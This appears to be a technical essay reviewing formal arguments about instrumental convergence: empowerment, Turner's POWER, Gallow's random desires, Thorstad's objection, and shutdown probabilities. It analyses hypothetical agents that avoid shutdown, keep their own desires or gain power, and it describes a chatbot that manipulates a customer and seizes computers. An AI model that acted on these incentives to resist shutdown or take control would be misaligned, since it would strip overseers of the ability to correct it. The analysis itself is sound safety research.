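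Eₖ(s) = max over p(a) of [I(A; S′ | s) + Σ p(s′ | s) Eₖ₋₁(s′)],

where Eₖ(s) is closed-loop empowerment with k steps left, S′ is the next state, the sum runs over its possible values s′, and E₀ is zero. With 10 states, 10 actions and 4 steps, this takes 31 small calculations with 10 actions in each. The open-loop measure instead requires one calculation over 10,000 sequences.

The recursion relies on recording every state, because directed information then adds up step by step. There is no such simple sum if only the final state counts. Large environments also require learned estimates, which can be difficult to obtain. Gregor and colleagues found that their first algorithm failed with neural networks until they stopped updating its reward and policy at the same time. The amount of computation needed is therefore a good reason to use open-loop measures in some settings but not in all.

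Another defence is that an agent can replan after every observation, so it will react in practice even if each plan assumes that it won't. The dam example shows when this is enough. Let g be the amount that building now brings in this year. A planner who ignores the coming survey builds now if g is above 0, while one who takes it into account builds now only if g is above 2. If g is between 0 and 2, the first planner builds and has no decision left to change when the survey arrives. Outside that range, both planners make the same decision this year, and replanning gives the first one the full benefit of the survey.

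Nuijten and de Vries tested replanning in an environment they call the Reactivity Maze. The agent moves among five locations and at first knows only that the goal is one of two of them. It can visit a cue that reveals the goal, but it then restarts from a random location. It also controls a dial. At the highest setting its moves always work, while at lower settings they are more likely to drop it into a safe place that it can't leave.

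With the dial at its highest setting, finishing at the goal earns 1 point and finishing at any of the other four locations loses 1. Finishing in the safe place earns 0.33. Each planner looked three steps ahead and replanned after every observation. The results over 100 runs were:

| Planner | Plans for later reactions? | Visited the cue | Best outcome | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated inference (tree search) | Yes | 100% | 95% | 0.927 |
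| Standard planner scoring fixed sequences | No | 55% | 12% | 0.065 |
| Joint model of states and actions | Yes | 100% | 98% | 0.967 |
| Same model with actions independent of states | No | 100% | 1% | −0.060 |

All four planners placed some value on gaining information, but two of them couldn't plan to use it. Those two did worse on average than an agent that always went to the safe place, even though they replanned at every step.

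The bottom row probably overstates how much open-loop planning hurts performance, because making actions independent of states prevents the model from representing how a fixed sequence would change the states, as well as from planning later reactions. The top two rows are a fairer comparison, because both planners ran in the same software and looked equally far ahead, and the standard planner could predict what each sequence would do. The standard planner, which scored only fixed sequences, still got the best outcome only 12% of the time, compared with 95% for the other planner. But Nuijten and de Vries designed the maze to expose this weakness, so the results are weak evidence of how often it matters in ordinary tasks.

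Replanning also doesn't make open-loop empowerment an accurate measure of an agent's options. An agent that replans is following a policy, so its options are those that policies offer. In the grid with traps, an agent that recalculated open-loop empowerment at every step could cross the square safely, but it would still head for the corridor because each calculation would leave out its ability to react to later observations.

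Gregor and colleagues conclude that "one should not use open loop policies even to measure empowerment". That seems too strong for worlds with little randomness and short horizons. If correct moves in their grid failed only 1% of the time, an open-loop agent that alternated its moves would have a 95% chance of getting through six actions without a reset, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100.

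## Which futures count as different

If the agent cares only about where it ends up, the live panel is better than the dead one because the agent can choose the place only on the live panel. Suppose the agent might also care how the coin fell and which button it pressed, and that the value of each combination of coin, button and place is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On both panels, the agent can then choose between two combinations after heads and two after tails, one for each button. The best policy is therefore worth 2/3 on average on both, and the live panel has no advantage. If the agent might care about the coin and the place but not the button, the averages are still 2/3 on the live panel and 1/2 on the dead one, because the dead panel allows only one result for each face of the coin.

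An agent that cares which button it presses has real choices even when the buttons do nothing. Turner explored this in an example with many steps, where the tendency to keep control can be overwhelming or absent, depending on which futures the agent's goals can distinguish.

### Flipping pixels

In the small version of Turner's example, an agent watches an image of four pixels, all black at the start, and takes 50 actions. Each action flips one pixel from black to white or back. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, the image freezes and the remaining 49 actions have no effect. If it flips pixel 2 first, it stays in control of the image to the end. The same is true of pixels 3 and 4, so we only need to compare pixels 1 and 2.

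Suppose a goal can assign a different value to every sequence of images (Turner calls such a sequence an observation history). After flipping pixel 1, the agent sees the same image for the rest of the run, so only one history is possible. After flipping pixel 2, it makes 49 more choices among four pixels, and each choice is visible in the image. That gives 4⁴⁹ histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

If a goal values each of the 4⁴⁹ + 1 histories differently, shuffling its values in every possible way gives each history the highest value equally often. Flipping pixel 1 is better only when the frozen history has the highest value, so flipping pixel 2 is better for 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) of the shuffled goals. If some histories have equal values, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good for at least that share. In Turner's larger version, with 10,000 pixels, the safe move leaves 10¹⁹⁶ histories.

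Suppose instead that goals can also depend on the agent's actions. After the image freezes, the agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip, and each sequence of 49 futile attempts now counts as a different history. Each first move therefore leads to 4⁴⁹ histories. We can pair each history that begins with pixel 1 with the one that begins with pixel 2 and continues with the same actions. Swapping the values a goal assigns to the two histories in every pair turns a goal that favours one first move into a goal that favours the other, so equal numbers of variants favour losing control and keeping it. Turner says optimal behaviour for goals like these will tend to look like random twitching.

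Turner also considers goals that give a reward for each state, as in an MDP. Each state consists of the time, the image and whether the agent still has control, and the agent stays in its final state forever. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore cares only about the final state. Losing control leads to one final state. Turner counts 16 after the safe move, one for each possible image, and concludes that the safe move is better under 16/17 of variants. But the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so the number of white pixels must be even after 50 flips. Only 8 of the 16 images meet this condition, so the fraction is 8/9. It would be 16/17 if the agent could also leave the image unchanged for a step.

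For goals that value every distinguishable result differently, the counts are:

| What goals can distinguish | Results after pixel 1 | Results after pixel 2 | Variants that favour keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the agent kept control | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹/(4⁴⁹ + 1) |
| Sequence of images and actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |

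The first row adapts Turner's remark that some very coarse descriptions can weaken the tendency to survive, even where that tendency would be at least 1,000 to 1 for goals over individual states. Finer distinctions strengthen the case for control as long as they separate results that only an agent in control can choose between, but weaken it once they separate options the agent still has after losing control.

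A partial loss of control gives the same pattern. Suppose flipping pixel 1 first leaves the agent able to flip only pixels 1 and 2. It then has 2⁴⁹ possible observation histories, compared with 4⁴⁹ after the safe move, so the safe move is better for all but about one in 10¹⁵ variants. If only the final state matters, the restricted agent has two possible results, since pixels 1 and 2 must end up both black or both white. The safe move still leaves eight possible results, so it is better for 4/5 of variants.

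Small details of the description can also matter. Suppose goals depend on the final image but not on whether the agent kept control. After 50 steps, an agent in control can't produce the frozen image because that image has one white pixel, so the fraction is still 8/9. After 51 steps, it can produce that image and seven others, so no goal favours losing control, and 1/8 of variants are indifferent.

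All these counts assume a world without chance. Turner expected goals over actions and observations to show no interesting tendency in a random world either, but said that how the theorems apply would depend on the details. Chance can create a tendency, though not one towards control, as in the following example. An agent's first move either freezes a screen or leaves it to show one of two images at random. The agent then presses one of two buttons. Its goal gives each combination of button and image a value drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

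Each button leads to one certain result if the screen is frozen, but to an even gamble between two results if the screen is random. Each gamble is worth the average of two draws. Averaging makes very high values rarer, so the better of two single draws beats the better of two such averages with probability 71/120, or about 59%. The agent is therefore somewhat more likely to freeze the screen than not.

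### The action log

A critic who posts as Ofer argued in several forum exchanges with Turner that realistic environments can resemble the last row of the table. The argument concerned POWER when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the states form a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Any two states at the same depth then have futures of the same shape, so they have the same POWER.

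The pixel example shows this with one action left. An agent in control can choose among four final images. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its POWER is 4/5, the average of the largest of four draws. An agent with a frozen image has POWER 1/2. Now suppose the state also includes a log of the agent's actions. The agent with the frozen image can then also choose among four final states, which differ only in the last line of the log, so its POWER rises to 4/5.

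Anyone can add such a log to a model without changing anything else in it. Ofer gave the example of a student who writes about every action on a blog that nobody reads. A detailed enough state may already contain a log. If it specifies the position of every atom, and the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, then the present state determines what the agent did, unless two actions would have had exactly the same effect. It would be strange if an unread blog could remove an agent's reasons to survive, and Ofer concluded that POWER with independent rewards doesn't match the ordinary idea of power in complex environments.

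Turner accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. Suppose that most goals in the original model favour avoiding shutdown. Each of these goals has a counterpart in the model with the log that gives the same reward to any two states that differ only in their logs. If we carry over the original distribution of goals to these counterparts, every policy has the same value as before, and the tendency to avoid shutdown is just as strong. It disappears only if we draw a new, independent reward for every combination of state and log. Under almost every goal, the reward then depends on the log as much as on everything else.

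Suppose that 90% of goals in the pixel example depend only on the final state, while the other 10% give an independent value to every sequence of actions. The probability that a random goal favours keeping control is then 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 85%, compared with 89% if all goals depend only on the final state. Adding a log to the model therefore weakens the tendency to favour keeping control only to the extent that goals depend on the log.

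Ofer asked why a log should be a special case, since a security camera could also record everything a robot does. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer affect what the camera records, whereas the log is assumed to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent is destroyed. Ofer then suggested imagining a robot shut in a box. The robot can't affect anything outside, which is nearly as bad as being dead if the box is a tiny part of the world, but its movements still change the full state.

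The box example is a better test than the log example because it doesn't need a supernatural recorder. A robot with a goal about the outside world has a reason to stay out of the box, but a robot whose goal assigns each arrangement of atoms its own independent value may not have one, because it can still choose among a vast number of arrangements inside. When people talk about power, they usually assume the first kind of goal.

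### Does the agent's design settle the matter?

Turner also argued that modellers aren't free to describe the environment however they like. An agent receives observations in one encoding and sends actions in another. Once designers have chosen both encodings, the world determines what the agent will observe after each action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the action taken, the result is a unique MDP.

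He illustrated the point with Pac-Man. When the discount rate is close to 1, avoiding the red ghost is optimal for most reward functions, because dying leaves Pac-Man stuck in a single game-over state. A critic might say that this state is actually 5 googolplex different states that look alike to us. Turner agreed that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once, since dying would offer so many choices. But he pointed out that this is a false claim about the agent's encoding, which anyone can check.

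The agent would also need to be able to choose among the 5 googolplex variants. If one were picked at random, dying would still give the agent only one lottery over them, however many its encoding could distinguish.

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with all of his reasoning. The world largely determines the model once designers have chosen an interface, but Shimi argued that choosing the interface is itself a modelling decision. A very crude version of Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and surviving forever. Each direction would then lead to only one outcome, so going the safe way would no longer count as seeking power.

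Shimi thought practical needs would rule out both extremes. Designers want an agent that performs well, which requires more than three states, and a model simple enough to use, which excludes a log of everything. Several interfaces might be acceptable, but Shimi expected them to be similar enough that choosing among them would probably not change the verdict on power-seeking.

Turner replied that he wasn't claiming there was one correct architecture. He said that to predict what future agents will do, we would combine our beliefs about how people will build them, the dynamics of the environment, and our beliefs about the reward functions each design would have, and that nothing subjective remains after that. This is true in the sense that the answer follows from the beliefs, but two people with different beliefs about future designs can get different answers.

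Shimi also worried that checking the 5 googolplex claim would require running an optimal agent, which might be dangerous. Turner answered that nobody would need to run it, because the encodings and the dynamics are enough to work out the model. That seems right for a video game. For a system that acts in the real world, the encodings may be easy to identify, but the dynamics are far too complicated for anyone to write down the full model.

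Ofer described a chatbot that acts as a salesperson, where the state is all the text that it and the customer have written. If the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer closes the window, different messages always lead to different states, and POWER is constant. Turner agreed but saw no problem, because most goals over such texts wouldn't favour any particular kind of message.

Ofer then clarified that by state he meant the location of every atom in a world like ours, and that the reward was the money the customer paid. A very capable chatbot might write a message that manipulated the customer, seized control of computers around the world and stopped anyone from interfering. Turner granted that the best policies for this reward might be very complicated. But he denied that most reward functions would favour such messages, because the chatbot could keep producing text whatever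 happened in the world.

Turner and Ofer were answering different questions, so both can be correct. Turner was asking what most reward functions over the states would favour, while Ofer had in mind a goal that someone might really give a salesperson. We can't tell from the interface whether the chatbot's goal will be about money, the words in the chat or the position of every atom.

The interface limits what an agent can respond to, but the agent's goal can depend on other things. Designers might calculate a reward from records that the agent never sees, and a trained agent might come to care about things that its observations reveal only indirectly. In the pixel example, an agent that sees only the image could still have a goal about which actions it takes. A goal can also depend only on the agent's observation history, in which case it doesn't depend on any trace of past actions that the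 agent never observes. Turner notes that reversible physics isn't enough to remove the tendency if the agent can't observe the full state.

Both sides agree on the physics, since they accept that the log leaves every other event unchanged. They disagree partly about representation. Turner is right that nobody can relabel an existing system's states at will, but Shimi is right that predictions about unbuilt systems require choosing an interface. Most of the dispute is about the prior over goals. Ofer is right that giving every state an independent reward isn't neutral, because the result depends on how finely we divide the world into states. But Turner is right that dividing it more finely changes nothing unless the goals change too.

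### A preference for simple goals

Ofer suggested weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, which would probably favour simple ones. Turner replied that POWER can use any distribution over reward functions, including one that favours simplicity. He also expected the goals people might want to give an agent to be highly structured, so he thought instrumental convergence would still exist in practice.

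A preference for simplicity would greatly reduce the weight of typical goals over action logs. Suppose a goal only sorts logs into good and bad. The pixel agent has 4⁵⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ possible logs, so an arbitrary goal of this kind takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits to describe, one for each log.

But some goals over actions are very short. As Turner pointed out, a reward for carrying out one particular list of actions is easy to write down. In the pixel example, a list of 50 actions takes only 100 bits, and "always try to flip pixel 1" takes fewer. Simple goals can favour either first move:

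| Goal | Better first flip |
|---|---|
| End with as many white pixels as possible | Pixel 2 |
| End with as few white pixels as possible | Pixel 2 |
| Make the image change as often as possible | Pixel 2 |
| Make the image change as rarely as possible | Pixel 1 |
| Try to flip pixel 2 as often as possible | Pixel 2 |
| Try to flip pixel 1 as often as possible | Pixel 1 |

Four of these six goals favour keeping control, but someone else's list of simple goals might have a different balance. The type of goal also matters. The two goals about the final image both favour control, even though they are opposites, while the two about actions favour opposite choices.

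If simpler goals are more likely, we also can't estimate probabilities just by counting variants. Suppose that every extra bit in a goal's shortest description halves its probability. Take a goal over observation histories that favours flipping pixel 1. Swapping the value of the frozen history with that of any of the 4⁴⁹ others gives a goal that favours pixel 2. We can describe one of these variants by describing the original goal, then using 98 bits to say which history to swap (since 4⁴⁹ = 2⁹⁸) and some number c of bits to explain how to make the swap.

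Each variant is then guaranteed to be at least 2⁻⁽⁹⁸⁺ᶜ⁾ times as likely as the original goal. The bounds for all 2⁹⁸ variants add up to 2⁻ᶜ, so the number of histories cancels out. If c is 10, the variants together are only guaranteed to be at least 1/1,024 as likely as the original.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that a similar argument would leave the conclusion largely intact. He withdrew the claim after Ofer objected that the extra bits may have to include a description of the whole environment, which could take far more than 100 bits. The objection shows only that a large number of variants no longer guarantees a high probability. It doesn't show that simple goals favour losing control, since many of the variants may have much shorter descriptions than this method gives them, and other simple goals may favour control too.

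Turner later considered goals that depend on a few features of each state rather than on each state separately. In one example, an agent can go left to reach two final squares, both marked with a triangle, or right to reach three, marked with circles or stars. If each square has its own reward and no two are equal, the best square is on the right for 3/5 of variants. If rewards depend only on the shape, there is one option on the left and two on the right, and the fraction rises to 2/3.

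Another of his examples uses coordinates as features. Going left ends at (−1, −1) and going right ends at (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The agent goes right if the sum of the weights is positive and left if it is negative. Swapping the weights doesn't change their sum, so all variants of a goal lead to the same choice, and we can't learn from shuffling which direction most goals favor. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know whether its designers, or its training, are more likely to produce positive or negative weights.

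## Whether more plans make a first move more likely

If an agent has ten plans, each equally likely to be the best for its goal, and nine begin with the same move, then that move is the right one with probability 9/10. Many arguments from open options rely on a calculation like this, but plans aren't always equally likely to be best. Gallow examines when they are by giving an imaginary superintelligent agent random desires and asking which acts those desires would favour.

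### Random desires

In Gallow's model, a world is a complete way that history could go, and the agent's desires give each world a number. An act is worth the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each world is if the agent performs the act. Desires count as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- A world's value is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as to be below μ by that amount.
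- The value of one world gives no information about the value of another.

Gallow mostly considers "grand world" decisions, in which each possible world can result from only one act, so the agent can care about which act it chose as well as the outcome.

Proposition 3 states that, given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely counterpart that ranks the two acts in the opposite order. Reflecting each value about μ, so that μ + x becomes μ − x, produces this counterpart.

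With three or more acts, equal odds in every pair don't guarantee equal odds overall. Suppose the values of worlds are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The value of act A then has a standard deviation of σ‖A‖, where

‖A‖ = √(Σ P(W | A)²), summed over all worlds W.

This is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds and 0.1 for an even spread over 100 worlds. Averaging over many worlds pulls an act's value towards μ, so the act is less likely to be either the best or the worst. By Proposition 4, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely it is to be the best. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their probabilities of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

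The result holds for three or more acts, but Gallow's proof does not account for how a wider spread lowers an act's chance of beating its rivals when its value falls below μ. Suppose an act has two similar rivals and beats each with probability p when its value is some distance above μ. It then beats both with probability p² at that distance above μ and (1 − p)² at the same distance below. A wider spread raises p, which raises the sum of these two probabilities. With one rival, the sum is p + (1 − p) = 1 whatever the spread, so the odds stay equal, as Proposition 3 requires.

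By Proposition 5, each act in a grand world decision with n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act gets close to this minimum if it is spread over so many worlds that it is worth about μ whatever the agent wants. It is then best only when the other n − 1 acts are all worth less than about μ.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Applying these results to decisions with several steps requires an assumption about how the agent treats its own later choices. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even if it would later do better by departing from it. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards, first working out what it will want to do at each later point and then choosing its first move accordingly.

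Gallow shows the difference with an agent that wants only paperclips and chooses whichever act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. A reliable predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand over 1. Before making that choice, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If it doesn't know the prediction, it prefers to hand over the 1, because doing so is a sign that it received the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing over the 1 would only leave it with one fewer paperclip.

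A resolute agent plans to keep the 90 and hand over the 1, and expects to end with 99. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would refuse to hand over the 1 if it learned the prediction, so the predictor would have given it nothing. The agent therefore pays 90 to stay ignorant, hands over the 1 and expects to end with 9. A sophisticated agent that could bind itself to a plan would behave like the resolute one.

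The two methods usually agree. If the agent's desires stay the same and nobody rewards it for what it is predicted to do, the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. Gallow's example "Take or Wait?" meets these conditions. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Suppose there are ten prizes, the agent must take the tenth if it reaches it, and its desires are normal.

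A resolute agent compares ten plans, one for each prize. Each plan is certain to yield its prize, so each is best with probability 1/10. Nine of them begin by waiting, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

A sophisticated agent predicts that, if it waits, it will take the best of the other nine prizes, so it compares the first prize with the highest of nine draws instead of comparing whole plans. The first prize has an even chance of beating any one of the others, but only a 1/10 chance of beating all nine.

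The probabilities match because the sophisticated agent can rely on its later choices. Suppose it knows that its desires will change overnight, and that tomorrow it will take the second prize whatever it wants today. Waiting is then worth only the second prize, so the agent waits with probability 1/2. A resolute agent that could hold itself to today's plan would still wait with probability 9/10. Both agents have the same number of plans that begin by waiting, but the sophisticated agent can't count on carrying out most of them.

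Gallow uses the same reasoning to argue that agents will often preserve their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes later, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Because it may also care whether its desires change, it compares the value of taking the first prize with new desires to the higher of the values of taking either prize with its current ones. With normal desires, it keeps its current desires with probability 2/3.

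### Two sequences and their first steps

In an online exchange with Gallow, a critic argued that most agents with random goals would gain technology and resources early, because more control over the world would be useful later. Gallow answered that there are two opposing biases. More plans begin with a move that gains power, which makes such a move more likely, but those plans tend to be less predictable, which makes it less likely. He didn't know which bias was stronger. He was confident only of Proposition 3, that for any two plans, a resolute agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

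The critic replied that Proposition 3 addresses the wrong question when the acts are long sequences. One sequence might consist of a million small edits to the world, while another begins with "improve technology" and continues with 999,999 larger edits. Either is equally likely to be better given random desires. But there are vastly more than two sequences to choose from, so nearly all the best ones could begin with "improve technology". The critic suggested asking instead whether a particular first action is best more than 1/n of the time when there are n possible first actions.

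The logic is sound, and "Take or Wait?" illustrates it. Taking the first prize and waiting for the second are equally likely to be the better plan, even though the agent waits nine times out of ten.

The critic also proposed removing both of Gallow's biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of actions the same after the improvement. A small edit would change a number by 0.01, and an amplified edit would change it by 0.1.

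A version with a single number shows what remains. The number starts at 0 and the agent has 99 steps. At each step it moves the number up or down by 0.01, but it can use the first step to improve its technology, after which every move is 0.1. The results still available after each first move are:

| What goals value independently | After a small edit | After improving technology |
|---|---|---|
| Each sequence of moves | 2⁹⁸ | 2⁹⁸ |
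| Each final number | 99 | 99 |
| Each interval between neighbouring whole numbers | 2 | 20 |

In the first two rows, better technology gives the agent no advantage, because it lets the agent reach numbers further from zero but not a larger number of them. In the third row, improving technology is never worse, and it is strictly better when the best of the 20 intervals is outside the two that small edits can reach, which happens 90% of the time.

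Gallow's third condition, applied to complete histories, gives the first row. The critic suggested drawing goals at random from smooth functions of the world's state, which give similar states similar values, as in the third row. Real goals are usually like this. For example, someone who wants a warm room is about as happy at 21.01 degrees as at 21. The critic's example therefore supports a tendency to improve technology, but only by dropping Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are independent.

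### One sure prize against two gambles

A small example can test how the number of plans matters when some outcomes depend on chance. An agent can take a sure prize worth a, or go to a table where it must choose one of two fair coin tosses. The first toss gives a prize worth b or c, and the second gives a prize worth d or e. Two of the three plans begin by going to the table, so simply counting plans gives that move a probability of 2/3.

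Suppose the five values are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sure prize is best if both of these differences are positive:

a − (b + c)/2 and a − (d + e)/2.

Each difference has variance 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The two differences share only a, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/(3/2) = 2/3. Two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). The agent therefore takes the sure prize with probability 0.366 and goes to the table about 63% of the time. If all three plans had certain results, the correlation would be 1/2 and the agent would take the sure prize with probability exactly 1/3.

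Under Gallow's conditions, a first move that leaves several plans open is at least as likely as one that leads to a single plan, but its advantage can be much smaller than the number of plans suggests. By Proposition 3, the agent prefers the first toss to the sure prize half the time, and adding a second toss can't make the agent less likely to go to the table. If the table offered 1,000 gambles, each spread evenly over a million worlds of its own, counting plans would imply a 99.9% chance of going there. With normally distributed desires, the agent would go there only about 50.1% of the time.

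Counting plans is also misleading when they share results. Suppose there is only one coin, and the agent sees it land before choosing. After heads it can take b or c, and after tails d or e. That makes four plans at the table, so counting them gives 80%, but the probability is 1 − arcsin(5/6)/π, or about 69%. The four plans are different combinations of the same four prizes, so they don't give the agent four independent chances of beating a. Gallow applies Propositions 4 and 5 to contingency plans, but his proofs require that no two plans share a world. Plans that differ only in how they respond to tails can both end in the same world after heads.

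A tendency to favour moves that leave more choices later can also lead an agent to risk its life, because having more plans doesn't make a move safer. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most twice, and the value it gives each possible ending is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Two of its three plans begin with roulette, and it chooses roulette first about 64% of the time.

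### When the worst outcomes matter most

The table's advantage also depends on how values are distributed. Return to the two coin tosses, and suppose the five prizes are really losses of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, in random order. The larger loss in a toss then outweighs everything else. The table is better only if at least one toss has no loss larger than the sure one. The number of smaller losses among the other four prizes decides how likely that is:

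| Losses smaller than the sure one | Chance that the table is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 |

When there are two smaller losses, they have to belong to the same toss. Two of the six possible pairs do, which gives 1/3. When there are three, one toss must contain two of them. The five rows are equally likely, so the table is better with probability

(0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1 + 1)/5 = 7/15,

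or about 47%. The move that begins twice as many plans is now the less likely choice. Proposition 3 doesn't apply, because these values aren't symmetric about their mean. Against a single toss, the sure prize is better 2/3 of the time.

If the same numbers are gains instead, the largest gain determines which option is better. The sure prize is better only if it is the largest of the five, so the table is better with probability 4/5.

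Of the 120 ways to assign the five losses, 56 favour the table and 64 favour the sure prize. For the five gains, 96 favour the table and 24 favour the sure prize. So no theorem that covers every goal could show that most permuted variants favour the same one of the two moves. Turner and colleagues' copy condition rightly gives no result here, because swapping prizes never turns a certain result into a coin toss. Tarsney proved that there must be pairs that no convergent ranking can order, and this example is one of them.

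Even the bias against chance depends on the normal distribution. Suppose each prize is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and its size is 10 raised to a power drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,000. These values meet all three of Gallow's conditions for random sampling. In each toss, one prize is nearly always far larger than the other, so halving its value rarely changes which option is best. Having two prizes also gives the toss two chances of an enormous gain. The sure prize is now best with probability about 30%, compared with 35% for each toss, so the agent favours leaving more to chance and goes to the table 70% of the time.

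*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid choosing a distribution over goals. It treats the human power to override an agent as a cost to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of this effect from premises about the agent's persistence. It leaves the size of the effect open, which limits what the argument can predict, because an agent will accept a small cost for a large enough gain elsewhere.

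### From most goals to a particular agent

A designer faces one agent, or a few similar ones, whose goals came from training. Thorstad argues that facts about permuted versions of an agent's goals are "motivationally inert", because the agent acts on the goals it actually has. Such facts can matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted goals.

Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them rank a crime highest. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but would hardly make Thorstad more likely to have become a criminal, because his values were shaped by his upbringing and capacity for moral learning rather than assigned at random. He expects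 something similar of a superintelligent system that can learn values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training.

This objection works against anyone who infers a probability directly from a count of variants. Krakovna and Kramar needed a separate assumption to make that inference, namely that training picks uniformly among the goals compatible with it. Thorstad also sees his objection as extending Gallow's work, since both suggest that we can conclude little about what agents will do without substantive assumptions about their goals.

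The best reply is that the count describes what happens when training fails. Tarsney notes that the argument for catastrophic risk requires that developers can't be very confident, before they deploy a system, that they have removed any default tendency towards power. The system's goals don't have to be random. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals, and checking a system's goals before it can act on them may be hard. Tarsney is unsure how hard this will be, and so how much weight the whole argument deserves.

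In a simple model, training gives an agent the intended values with probability q, and otherwise a random shuffle of them. With Thorstad's four acts, three of which are crimes, the chance that the agent prefers a crime is (1 − q) × 3/4, or 0.75% if q is 99%. With 999 crimes instead of three, it is 0.999%. Thorstad is right that the number of bad options makes little difference, since the risk cannot exceed 1 − q. But a 1% risk would be far too high if the crime were the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and the number of bad options is a reason to think that most failures of this kind would be harmful.

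The reply's weak point is its assumption that failed training shuffles values at random. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This unintended goal was closely tied to the intended one. Many shuffled goals, such as avoiding both keys and chests, would have failed during training. To estimate the risk, we would need to know which unintended goals training tends to produce and how many of them favour gaining power.

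Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from broader data. He cites GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which said it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do with the power to act. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) is more systematic. It uses a second model to score trained models' responses on six kinds of task based on the classic instrumental goals, and concludes that criticisms like Gallow's do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". Its scores also measure what models write, so they can show whether training makes power-seeking reasoning more common, but they give only indirect evidence of whether a system would act on it.

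## Shutdown under each way of counting

Switching an agent off should be the clearest case of closing its options, yet the two simplest counts don't register it. Suppose an agent has four buttons. While it is running, each button takes it to a different one of four rooms, wherever it is now. Once it is off, pressing any button leaves it off. Turner and colleagues define a terminal state in the same way, as one where every action is still available but leads straight back to that state. For an agent looking three steps ahead, the measures are:

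| Quantity | Running | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences | 64 | 64 |
| Policies (a button for each of the five states) | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Reachable final states | 4 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Visit distributions that are the single best choice for some goal | 4 | 1 |
| Lotteries over final states | Infinitely many | 1 |
| POWER, with uniform rewards | 4/5 | 1/2 |

The values in the first two rows could fall only if shutdown also removed the buttons from the model. Empowerment falls to zero because nothing the agent does can affect its sensor reading. But some running agents also have zero empowerment, including the one with walls on all four sides. Open-loop empowerment is zero for both the live panel and the dead one, so shutting down an agent whose only control comes from reacting to a coin would not change its score.

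### One final state among several

These figures describe what the agent loses, but not how often it would choose to avoid the loss. Suppose it can either shut down or end up in any of k other final states. It cares only about where it ends up, and its rewards for the k + 1 states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero and each state is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best with probability

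1/(k + 1).

This is 20% with four rooms and 1% with 99, whatever the distribution.

According to the corollary that Turner and colleagues apply to shutdown, far-sighted agents tend not to stay forever in any particular state. They may still pass through it, as a robot might stop briefly in the centre of a room even if it would rather settle elsewhere. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so one that wants to end up anywhere else has to avoid it completely.

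The 1/(k + 1) figure assumes that an agent that shuts down keeps receiving the reward for that state forever. In Krakovna and Kramar's model it receives the reward only once, which can make shutdown much less likely to be best. With four rooms, a discount rate of 0.9 and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, staying in the best room is worth ten times that room's reward. Shutdown is therefore best only if its reward is more than ten times the best room's. The probability of this is 1/5 × (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 50,000. Their theorem guarantees only that at least 4/5 of the goals avoid shutdown.

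If the rewards instead run from −1 to 1, the probability rises to about 6.4%, because all four rooms may now have negative rewards and shutdown ends the losses. This change makes no difference if the shutdown reward lasts forever. Whether the agent can stop its losses by shutting down therefore matters as much here as the number of rooms.

### When shutdown has several results

Real shutdowns can also differ from one another. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can never leave. The set can include states in which the agent has handed control to humans for the rest of the run. If the agent can choose among m such states and values each one independently, some form of shutdown is best with probability

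m/(k + m).

With four rooms and 16 shutdown states, this is 80%.

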